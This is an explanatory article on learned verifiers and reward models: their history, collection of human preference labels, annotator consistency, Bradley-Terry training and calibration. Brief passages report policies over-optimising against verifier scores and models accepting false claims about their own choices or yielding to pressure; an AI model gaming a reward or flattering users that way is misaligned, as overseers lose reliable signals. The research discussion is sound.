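# Aligning Learned Verifier Models with Human Preference Judgments

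## What a learned verifier is and what it is meant to copy

A learned verifier is a model that checks the outputs of another model. It takes a task and one or more outputs and returns a verdict, a score, or a choice between the outputs. Most verifiers learn from human judgments. People read pairs of answers and mark the better one, and the verifier learns to predict which answer they would prefer in pairs that nobody has read, so that it can take over part of the reading.

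Learned verifiers are needed because chatbots produce more replies than people can check. By mid-2025, ChatGPT's users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. A year later, OpenAI reported more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If a person needs one minute to check a reply, checking a day's replies to those messages would occupy about five million people for eight hours. Checking only one reply in a thousand would still occupy about five thousand.

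Much of what models now produce also takes a person longer than a minute to judge. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated code reviewer at OpenAI that was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) a day by October 2025. In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out that human evaluation becomes more expensive as models reason at greater length and act over more steps, and that on tasks near expert level, human evaluators may need a model's help to find the errors.

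### Where the method came from

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train agents on tasks for which nobody could write a scoring formula, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. A person can recognise a good backflip, but these agents learn from hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying someone to score all of it would have been too expensive.

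So the researchers put a model between the people and the agent. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds on average. The model, a second network, learned to score each moment of behaviour so that the clip with the higher total was the one people were more likely to pick. The agent trained on those scores while people kept comparing new clips. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and each new behaviour, including the backflip, took about an hour of human time.

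Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to summarising text in 2020, as described in OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback*. About 80 contractors compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and a model learned to predict which summary they would pick. OpenAI then trained a language model against that model's score for a million episodes, each with one summary and one score. At a minute per summary, the 80 contractors could have scored the million by hand in about five weeks of full-time work, but that would have covered only one training run, and training would have had to pause for each score. In human evaluations, the trained 1.3-billion-parameter model beat a 12-billion-parameter model that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries. OpenAI called the learned score "only a proxy for human preferences", since it rested on a small number of comparisons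 from a narrow range of summaries.

A year later, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built a verifier without human preference judgments. They collected 8,500 school arithmetic problems with known answers. They briefly trained one model to write solutions, had it write 100 for each training problem, and labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final number alone. A separate model, the verifier, learned from those labels to estimate the probability that a solution was correct. For each new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one with the highest estimate. This improved performance about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size would have.

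Nobody in that experiment compared two solutions or said which they preferred. Human judgment came in only through the people who wrote the problems and worked out the answers. So a verifier does not have to learn from preferences, but it does need some record of which outputs were good, and it learns the flaws in that record. For example, some solutions reached the right number by faulty reasoning, and Cobbe and colleagues labeled these correct too.

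### Verifier, reward model, judge

The terms for these models developed separately and overlap in confusing ways. "Verifier" in the broad sense covers any model that takes a task and an output and returns a verdict, a score or a choice. A scoring verifier, which most authors call a reward model, returns one number per output. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the common kind as a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into a single number. A reasoning verifier, which many authors call a generative reward model, writes out an analysis before its verdict.

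The term "judge" spread with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), in which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues prompted general-purpose models such as GPT-4 to compare or grade chatbot answers without special training. Developers had often used human feedback to train these models as assistants, so human judgments had still shaped them.

At first, people trained reward models and prompted judges, but the distinction has since become less clear. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a language model for Indian languages, uses both names for a single trained model that reasons over two responses, scores and ranks them, and supplies the training signal.

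The term "verifier" causes the most confusion. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a judge, which forms an overall opinion, from a verifier, which confirms that something is correct. But its verifier is also a general-purpose model with a prompt, and differs from an ordinary judge largely in how it computes the score. An ordinary judge reports its single most probable grade, which produced ties in 27% of comparisons on a benchmark of command-line tasks. The verifier instead averages all the possible grades, weighted by their probabilities, then averages again over repeated runs and several criteria.

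*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) uses "verifier" in a much stronger sense. Its verifier returns 0 or 1, and that answer *defines* correctness, while the reward model is only a noisy proxy for it. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) counts four things as verifiers: exact string matching, a program that compares mathematical expressions, running code against tests, and a small language model that answers yes or no, which is the only learned one of the four. Cobbe and colleagues' kind of verifier got a new name in 2022, "outcome reward model". Lambert notes that some authors now use this name for any model trained to predict whether an answer is correct.

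A model's label therefore tells a reader little. It is more useful to know whose judgment the model learned to predict.

### Three targets

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller to give a 20 kg child, and the right dose is 15 mg per kilogram, or 300 mg. The chatbot drafts three answers. The first is warm, fluent and well organised, but gives the dose as 600 mg. The second is cautious and includes several sensible warnings, but gives 150 mg. The third gives 300 mg in one blunt line.

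An annotator, a person who judges outputs for a dataset, has two minutes and no reference book, and she picks the fluent answer. A panel of five then discusses the same three drafts. One member thinks 600 mg sounds like an adult's dose and persuades the others, and they settle on the cautious answer because its low number looks safe. Their choice is the human consensus, which is the majority or adjudicated judgment of several annotators on one item. It is better than the first annotator's choice but still wrong, because it gives the child half the dose she needs. The blunt answer, which no one picked, is the only correct one.

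A verifier that chose the 600 mg answer would predict this annotator's judgments very well but would be dangerous to use for checking medical advice. Readers can miss this problem in published accuracy figures because "accuracy" may mean agreement with any of the three.

One annotator's judgments differ from a panel's partly because people misread, hurry, and click the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such errors when they fitted their model by assuming a 10% chance that the person had answered at random. These errors can also make a good verifier look mediocre when it is compared with individual annotators. If individual annotators agree with the consensus 75% of the time, a verifier that reproduced the consensus perfectly would agree with a randomly chosen annotator only 75% of the time.

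Adding annotators averages out individual slips but does not remove an error that everyone shares. Fifty more people without a reference book would probably not have found 300 mg. Correcting a shared error takes something other than more opinions, such as a reference text, a calculation, or a test that can be run.

Zheng and colleagues reported an early case of a model that matched human preferences well but judged correctness badly. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences in over 80% of comparisons, about as often as people agreed with each other. On ten mathematics questions, GPT-4 with the standard prompt accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. At least one was an elementary problem that GPT-4 could solve when asked separately, but the wrong answers it was judging misled it. With a reference solution in the prompt, the failures fell to 3 of 20. Twenty trials is a small sample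 and GPT-4 is long out of date, but correctness remains hard to judge on harder material. When Kwok and colleagues used the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash to score attempts at command-line tasks, it scored the successful attempt above the failed one in 78.3% of pairs at best.

Some recent work deliberately separates the targets. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which evaluates websites built by models, treats predicting which site people will prefer and verifying that a site works correctly as separate tasks. It uses a prompted language model for both tasks and a trained reward model only for predicting preferences. A verifier may also have no established link to any of the three targets. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* compares its judge with labels generated by another model, and acknowledges that the judge has not been validated against the preferences of Indian-language speakers.

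Not every task has all three targets. A poem, for example, may have no standard of correctness beyond what readers think of it.

### Three uses

The damage a wrong verdict does depends on what happens to the verdict next.

To measure a system, someone runs the verifier over many outputs and reports the average. Zheng and colleagues wanted a verifier for this purpose because human evaluation of chatbots, the gold standard, was too slow and costly to repeat for every new model. The averages can rank systems correctly even when the verifier makes mistakes. Suppose a system's answers are good 70% of the time, and the verifier misjudges 10% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. Out of 100 answers, it passes 63 of the 70 good ones and 3 of the 30 bad ones, for a score of 66%. A system whose answers are good 80% of the time would score 74%. Both scores are too low, but the ranking is correct. The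 ranking may be wrong if the verifier favours one system's writing style, and a larger sample will not correct that bias.

Errors matter more when a verifier passes or rejects single outputs, because each one affects somebody. Trębacz and colleagues wanted their code reviewer to raise a finding only when the expected benefit of catching a real bug outweighs the effort of checking the finding plus the expected harm from a false alarm. They accepted that the reviewer would miss somewhat more bugs, because they reasoned that engineers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that OpenAI's coding agent had written entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code.

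Best-of-n selection is a variant of the same use. The policy (the model under inspection or training) produces n outputs for one task, the verifier scores each, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The policy does not change. If it solves a task one time in five, ten independent attempts contain at least one success with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A perfect verifier would reach that 89%, and one that chose at random would stay at 20%, so where a verifier falls between them depends on the quality of its scores. Kwok and colleagues found that a perfect verifier choosing from every attempt on the leaderboard of their command-line benchmark would solve 98.9% of the tasks, while their own system solved 86.5%.

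Training uses the verifier's scores to update the policy. Yang and colleagues describe one widely used procedure, group relative policy optimisation. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, the verifier scores them, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 2, 4, 4 and 6 become roughly −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. The update then makes the highest-scoring answer more likely and the lowest-scoring answer less likely. If all the answers get the same score, the policy learns nothing from that group. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, training discarded 35–49% of the groups with pass/fail scores for this reason, but none of the groups the judge scored.

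Over many updates, this procedure pushes the policy towards whatever earns a high score, including outputs the verifier overrates. This can lead to over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while quality by an independent standard falls. Anything the verifier is not shown can also drift unchecked. For example, the Indian-language judge was not shown the policy's hidden reasoning, and the length of that reasoning drifted.

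Trębacz and colleagues think that using a single verifier for training and for deployed review "risks failure in both". In training they want a verifier that catches as many potential mistakes as possible, even if it raises false alarms, while engineers need few false alarms, even if the verifier misses some mistakes. *CompassVerifier* (2025) nevertheless presents one model for two uses, scoring systems on benchmarks and supplying rewards in training. A difference in task helps reconcile the two positions. *CompassVerifier* checks final answers, and whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on how the verdict will be used. A verifier that reviews code has to guess what the developer intended, and the harm from a wrong guess depends on whether it reaches a model in training or an engineer.

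## Collecting the human judgments

Before training a verifier, developers have to decide what to ask people, whom to ask, and how often to repeat a question. These decisions are hard to reverse because nobody can later recover details that the interface did not record.

### What to ask

Most projects have people choose the better of two answers, partly because people use rating scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts made the same aesthetic judgments in both formats. On a five-point scale, one expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81% across experts. The experts agreed more closely when they chose between pairs. Their correlations with the consensus ranking ranged from 0.78 to 0.92, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings.

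Comparisons also reveal differences that a coarse rating scale misses. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate two answers separately and then choose between them. When the two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases.

A comparison shows which output is better, but not whether either is acceptable. If two drafts both give the wrong dose for a child, one still wins. A project that will pass or reject single outputs therefore also needs absolute judgments, even ones as crude as "acceptable" or "unacceptable". *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that comparisons alone also can't always identify which model a person would prefer overall. Suppose two chatbots differ on only two prompts: the first gives better medical advice, and the second writes a better limerick.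 Two people agree on both comparisons, but one cares more about the medical advice and the other about the limerick. They want different chatbots, yet their comparison records are identical, so no method that uses only those records can choose correctly for both.

A rubric splits the judgment into separate criteria, which helps because broad words mean different things to different people. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Asking separately about accuracy and completeness leaves less to interpretation, but takes longer. Some projects also ask annotators to explain each choice in a sentence or two. These explanations help a team spot misread instructions, but they are weaker evidence of why an annotator made a choice, as an experiment described below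 shows.

Wang and colleagues did not allow ties in HelpSteer2-Preference, so that annotators would have to pick a side and look closely at small differences. The only alternative was to mark "neither response is valid". In the aesthetic judgments, the experts who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus, which lends this choice some support. But the HelpSteer2-Preference annotators still disagreed. For 22% of the pairs, their votes split so that the average preference rounded to zero, and the team dropped those pairs from training after collecting three labels for each.

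People also differ about what counts as a tie. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared a language-model judge with one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese, on about 100 comparisons per language. When neither called a tie, the model and the speaker picked the same winner 88–93% of the time, so most of their disagreement was about ties. It seems safer to allow ties, define them in the instructions, and record whether each preference is slight or strong. If raters are forced to choose, a team can't tell later which choices would have been ties, but it can always drop ties that were recorded.

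### Whom to ask, and about which outputs

Crowd workers are cheap and quick to recruit, and they suit questions that any careful reader can answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) paid participants $14 an hour and discarded 151 of 972 judgments after quality checks.

Specialist questions need annotators with relevant expertise. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), by Wang, Zeng and colleagues, used more than 6,400 annotators and required relevant degrees for science questions and software engineering experience for code. Annotators could search the web but not use language models. Their labels still varied by vendor. Annotators from one vendor mostly gave clear preferences, while those from the vendor that handled the non-English prompts hedged more often. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors' training of their staff or easier prompts explain the difference. Either way, "slightly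 better" may not mean the same thing from different vendors.

Users know things that outside annotators don't. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people judged pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT questions. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the person. Under ordinary instructions, people preferred the personalised answer in 38.7% of comparisons and the other in 41.9%. A language-model judge given the same stored facts predicted their strong preferences only 59.6% of the time. But users may reward a model for agreeing with them. For this reason, Lambert leaves open in his textbook chapter *Preference Data* whether people should judge answers to their own prompts.

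Lambert also recommends collecting judgments on outputs from the current policy or closely related models. Models make different mistakes, so a verifier trained to detect an old model's mistakes may miss a new one's. The data therefore becomes less useful as the policy changes. Lambert says a typical contract with a data vendor runs for about six weeks, with weekly deliveries, and a smaller one costs around $500,000. Teams often discard much of the early batches. Outputs from older or other models are still useful for a verifier that will compare several systems.

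### Why some items need several labels

With a budget of 3,000 labels, a team can label 3,000 pairs once each or 1,000 pairs three times each. Labeling more pairs may be better if the labels are only used for training, but with one label per pair, the team can't measure how often its annotators disagree.

If each annotator picks the better answer 75% of the time and their errors are independent, two annotators will agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of pairs. A team that observes 62.5% agreement can therefore infer the 75% accuracy. The team can also get more accurate labels by taking a majority vote, which is right 84% of the time with three such annotators and 90% with five.

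A team needs this information in all the later steps, including to decide which training labels deserve less weight and to know the best accuracy a verifier could reach. To judge whether a verifier could replace an annotator, the team also needs to compare both with the same panel.

Filtering can destroy much of this information. In HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five annotators scored each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The team kept the three most similar scores and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points. If a pair's scores were −2, −2, −1, +2 and +3, this rule would keep the first three, and the pair would enter the dataset as a unanimous preference for the first answer, although two of the five annotators preferred the second.

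This kind of filtering makes agreement look much better. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would give, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues used a version that penalises large disagreements more, and it rose from 0.489 on the raw labels to 0.878 after all the filtering. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports only 0.268 on unfiltered labels from another dataset, MultiPref. Filtered pairs may be better for training, but they make an easy test. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that models' scores matched human ratings substantially less well where annotators disagreed or the answers were of similar quality. All the raw labels are therefore worth keeping, including those left out of the training set.

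### Do the labels measure a preference?

Averaging more labels recovers people's preference only if they have one, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators often do not. They draw on survey research going back to a 1964 study by Converse, in which many people who answered the same political question months apart gave nearly unrelated answers. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. The person has no opinion but replies anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In other cases, people construct a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind, so different wording produces a different preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people usually have stable preferences between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one. They are mainly concerned about judgments of harm, neutrality and other contested values.

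A team can check labels for consistency by showing annotators the same item again later, rewording it, reversing the order of the two answers, or asking about related items. None of these checks catches an annotator who consistently reads "helpful" in a way the team did not intend. To detect that, the team needs to interview annotators or compare groups of them.

In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone scored identical replies at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave the same routine greeting 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes. They also used PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful it would be to answer a prompt, to compare ratings of differently worded prompts that made the same request. In 16.7% of these comparisons, one person's two ratings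 differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. However, there were only three such pairs of prompts, and a single researcher judged them equivalent.

Ghafouri and colleagues then measured each PluriHarms annotator's consistency by comparing how much their ratings varied within one theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with how much they varied within random sets of that person's ratings. The less consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. Removing the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. In an appendix, they simulated panels of five. Panels drawn from the more consistent half reversed the verdict of panels drawn from all annotators on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half reversed it on 11.

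The choice of annotators decides many close verdicts, but this does not show that the filtered verdicts are better. A theme like self-harm includes both worried questions and requests for methods. An annotator who rates the worried questions near 0 and the requests near 100 looks inconsistent on this measure despite judging well. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a trained verifier.

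A cleaner test is to give the same person the same pair twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 pairs again, and they preferred the same answer in 68% of them. Two explanations fit that figure. Participants may have had a settled preference on every pair and clicked against it one time in five, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Or they may have had firm preferences on 36% of the pairs and chosen at random on the other 64%, where half their answers would match by luck. Collecting more labels would average out the errors in the first case but add nothing on most pairs in the second. The explanation probably varies by pair, since people repeated 74% of their strong preferences but only 59% of their slight ones, though the 59% is based on just 29 pairs.

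### Swapped choices and swapped labels

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators notice when their choice is swapped. Fifty crowd workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some of the choices, a new page showed the chosen answer alone and asked the worker to justify it. On four of the 20 pairs, the page instead showed the rejected answer, labelled as the one the worker had selected. The workers failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One worker chose an answer linking the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, the worker praised it as specific and accurate.

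The original clicks were still the workers' own, so the 91% is not an error rate for labels. It also doesn't show that the workers had no preference, because in 69 of the 200 cases the written reason fitted the answer the worker had really chosen, so some memory of it had survived. Another 71 reasons were too vague to match to either answer, and 42 fitted the swapped answer. Those 42 are the best evidence here against treating written reasons as accounts of why people chose. The workers could not see both answers while writing, which professional annotation platforms often allow.

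Wu tried a similar trick on fifteen language models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, by calmly telling each that it had chosen the other answer. Nine almost always corrected the false claim, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of trials. Some models relied on their earlier reasoning to make the correction. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 1.5% of the false claims with that reasoning in the conversation and 52% without it. Open pressure worked far better than the trick. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but urged it to reconsider, the median acceptance rate across thirteen models was 91%.

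Wu's last experiment measured how much wrong labels harm verifiers. Wu took 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, swapped the winner and loser in a random share of them, and trained scoring verifiers on them, leaving the test labels unchanged. With 10%, 20% and 30% of the training labels swapped, pairwise accuracy (the share of test pairs in which the verifier scores the preferred answer higher) fell by only 0.9, 2.5 and 4.5 percentage points. At 50% it fell by 17.4 points, to chance. The average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers shrank much sooner. It halved with about 16% of the labels swapped in a model with 86 million parameters, and with about 33% swapped in one with 2 billion.

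Random labeling errors can shrink the gap between a verifier's scores for two answers without changing which answer it ranks higher. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B. If 30% of the labels are randomly swapped, A wins 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time. A verifier that learns from these labels still picks A, but the usual training method fits the score gap to the logarithm of the odds, which falls from ln(80/20) = 1.39 to ln(62/38) = 0.49.

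Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, so a smaller gap does no harm by itself. The change in order is more worrying. With 10% of the labels swapped, the smaller verifier changed its pick on 11% of test pairs. Its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so these changes must have mostly cancelled out, with about 6% of the pairs going from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Some of the changes may be ordinary variation between training runs.

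Which labels are wrong also matters. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller verifier changed 40% of its picks, compared with 23% for the 30% with the largest gaps. People's judgments seem least stable on close pairs, so real labelling errors may do more damage than random swaps at the same rate. Training methods that correct for purely random errors would not fully repair this damage.

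Wu also had the verifiers choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The verifier trained on unswapped labels was the standard for judging the selected answers, and no people judged them. Selection helped less as the share of swapped labels grew, and at 50% it didn't help at all, although that verifier's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. The 50% result is unsurprising, since those labels carry no information, and an ordinary accuracy check would have revealed the problem.

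### When experts disagree

Better-qualified annotators do not necessarily agree more. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 responses from four language models to invented mental-health messages. After practising with the rubric together for 90 minutes, each psychiatrist rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

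The table shows the raters' agreement as an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses rather than between the raters. Values below 0.40 count as poor.

| Factor | One psychiatrist's rating | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
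| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts than about responses about ADHD. Ratings for the severity and the likelihood of harm correlated at 0.91, so the rubric did not always produce separate judgments of the two.

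Interviews explained the lowest figure. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for boundaries because they reserved high marks for responses in which the model stated that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and was not presented as therapy. Jafari and colleagues see this as a conflict of values that averaging cannot resolve. But part of it looks like a gap in the rubric. If the rubric had specified whether an explicit disclaimer was required, both psychiatrists could have applied the same rule even if they disagreed about whether it was a good one.

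### Noise or values

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, treat disagreement as noise. They assume that each pair has one true label, which nobody observes, and that each annotator reports it with their own pattern of errors. Their method guesses the true labels, estimates each annotator's errors from that guess, uses those estimates to improve the guess, and repeats until the results settle. Training then gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. On MultiPref, the method classed 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% for a simple vote, and left them out of training. Models trained this way did better on most of the automatic benchmarks the researchers tried, often by one to three points.

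This method rates annotators as reliable if they tend to agree with the inferred answer. If the other two psychiatrists had broadly agreed about boundaries, it would probably have rated the one who insisted on disclaimers as unreliable, however consistently that person applied the standard.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, start instead from the view that a prompt can have more than one acceptable answer. For example, a question about the year of independence could be answered with 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. They asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. For 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two answers had majority support. A forced choice would have hidden this by producing a single winner for every prompt.

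That 79% is weaker evidence for plural values than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers, and if each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. The case for plural values therefore rests on the written reasons, some of which describe coherent local or cultural views. The study does show that several answers can be good enough, which a record of only the winning answer leaves out.

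If disagreement is noise, a team should collect more labels, combine them by a majority or reliability-weighted vote, and give contested pairs less influence. If it reflects differing values, a larger panel only measures the split more precisely. A majority vote then imposes the larger group's standard, and an average can produce a score nobody would defend, such as a 3 for a response that one psychiatrist rated 4 and another 2. It would be better to record the share of people on each side or keep a separate label for each standard. Sometimes a person with the authority should choose the standard and write it into the rubric.

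A team can find out why people disagree by asking the same people the same questions again. If the disagreement is noise, people will contradict their own earlier answers about as often as they contradict each other. If it comes from different values or different readings of the question, each person will repeat their earlier answer.

### A plan for a small project

Suppose a small team wants a verifier for a chatbot that answers tenants' questions about housing law. The team hires six annotators who know the subject and divides the work as follows.

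| Part | Pairs | Labels per pair | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 30 | 6 | 180 |
| Training pairs | 900 | 1 | 900 |
| Random sample for checking | 300 | 3 | 900 |
| Repeats, 20 per annotator | – | – | 120 |
| Total | | | 2,100 |

At three minutes each, this comes to 105 hours, which would cost about $1,500 at $14 an hour or $10,500 at a specialist's rate of $100. Nine hundred pairs is a small training set, but it can be enough to adapt an existing model. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used 291 strong preferences to develop a verifier that combines a dozen rubric scores. The verifier predicted the choices of people outside its training data 72.8% of the time.

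The prompts should be questions from real tenants. In about two-thirds of the pairs, both answers come from the current chatbot, and in the rest one comes from an older version or another model. Annotators first mark each answer as acceptable, unacceptable or impossible to judge. Then they mark one as slightly or strongly better, or call a tie. They add a one-sentence reason for each of the 300 checking pairs. They may look up the law but may not ask a chatbot. The software randomises which answer comes first, since annotators in HelpSteer2-Preference chose the second answer 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%. It also stores every raw label with the annotator's ID, the order of the answers, the time and the model version.

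After the pilot, the six annotators discuss where they differed, and the team rewrites the instructions once. The 300 checking pairs stay out of training. As Ghafouri and colleagues advise, each annotator judges 5–8% of their items a second time, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, in a later session if possible and never within 20 items of the original. Twenty repeats can expose someone who answers almost at random, but the estimate of each person's consistency is still uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. Pooling all 120 repeats gives an estimate of the group's consistency that is uncertain by about 8 points.

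Before it sees the labels, the team should decide what it will do with the results. If annotators contradict themselves on one kind of question, such as tone, the team rewords the question or drops it. If each annotator is consistent but they disagree with one another, the team reads their reasons and considers whether a clearer rule would resolve the disagreement. If it would not, the team keeps the split in the checking set, recorded as two votes to one.

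## Training a verifier that gives a score

To train a scoring verifier on the comparisons they have collected, teams usually use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons.

### From choices to a loss

The Bradley-Terry model assigns every answer a score. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

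P(A over B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. One reason to choose this function is that the formula follows exactly if a reader's impression of an answer is its score plus a random error from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) therefore treats Bradley-Terry as a special case of a wider family of models, in which each answer has a distribution of possible scores.

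Real preferences can break the assumption. If 70% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, each gap in score is ln(70/30) = 0.85. The gap between A and C must then be 1.69, which means 84% of people must prefer A to C. If the real figure is different, no set of scores fits all three comparisons. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states the general rule that scores can reproduce the preferences exactly only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons. Developers fit the model whether or not this holds. Even a perfect fit doesn't show that the scores measure considered judgment, because a consistent habit, such as favouring familiar formats, fits just as well.

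To train the verifier, developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. Each pair then contributes

loss = −ln σ(winner's score − loser's score)

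and training reduces the average over all pairs. This is ordinary logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

Suppose the verifier scores the winner 2.0 and the loser 1.2. The gap is 0.8, the predicted probability of the recorded choice is 0.69, and the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. The gradient weight, which determines how strongly the pair affects the two scores, is 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. If one step moved each score by that amount, they would become 2.31 and 0.89, and the predicted probability would rise to 0.81. A real step changes the network's parameters instead, so it also shifts the scores of other answers.

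| Winner's score minus loser's | Predicted probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| −3.0 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

Training adjusts the verifier most for pairs it ranks wrongly by a wide margin and barely adjusts it for pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. This is efficient if the labels are right, but if an annotator misclicks on an easy pair, the wrong label affects the verifier about twenty times as much as the right one would have.

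### Why the score is not a pass mark

Training on comparisons determines only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, not their overall level. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves those differences unchanged, so the predicted probabilities and the loss don't change either. A score of −5 could therefore belong to the best answer to one prompt and the worst answer to another. When Wang and colleagues ran their best HelpSteer2-Preference verifier on a standard benchmark, its scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.65.

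The unknown level does not affect best-of-n selection or group relative policy optimisation, because both compare answers to a single prompt and the level cancels out. When the scores are used to compare two systems, it cancels only if both answer the same prompts.

The problem matters when a team uses the verifier to pass or reject single outputs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step that converts scores into probabilities. The team needs absolute judgments for this step, like the "acceptable" and "unacceptable" marks in the tenants' chatbot project. It runs the verifier on the marked answers and calculates the share that people accepted at each score. Suppose people accepted 85% of the answers that scored between 3 and 4, and 96% of those above 4. A team that can tolerate one bad answer in twenty would set the pass mark at 4.

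A single pass mark still assumes that a score of 4 means the same thing for every prompt. The team can check this by comparing acceptance rates at the same score across kinds of question, such as deposits and evictions. If the rates differ, it can set a pass mark for each kind. If the team has a barely acceptable answer to a question, it can pass only the answers to that question that score higher than that one, since the preference comparisons determine the difference in score between two answers to the same question.

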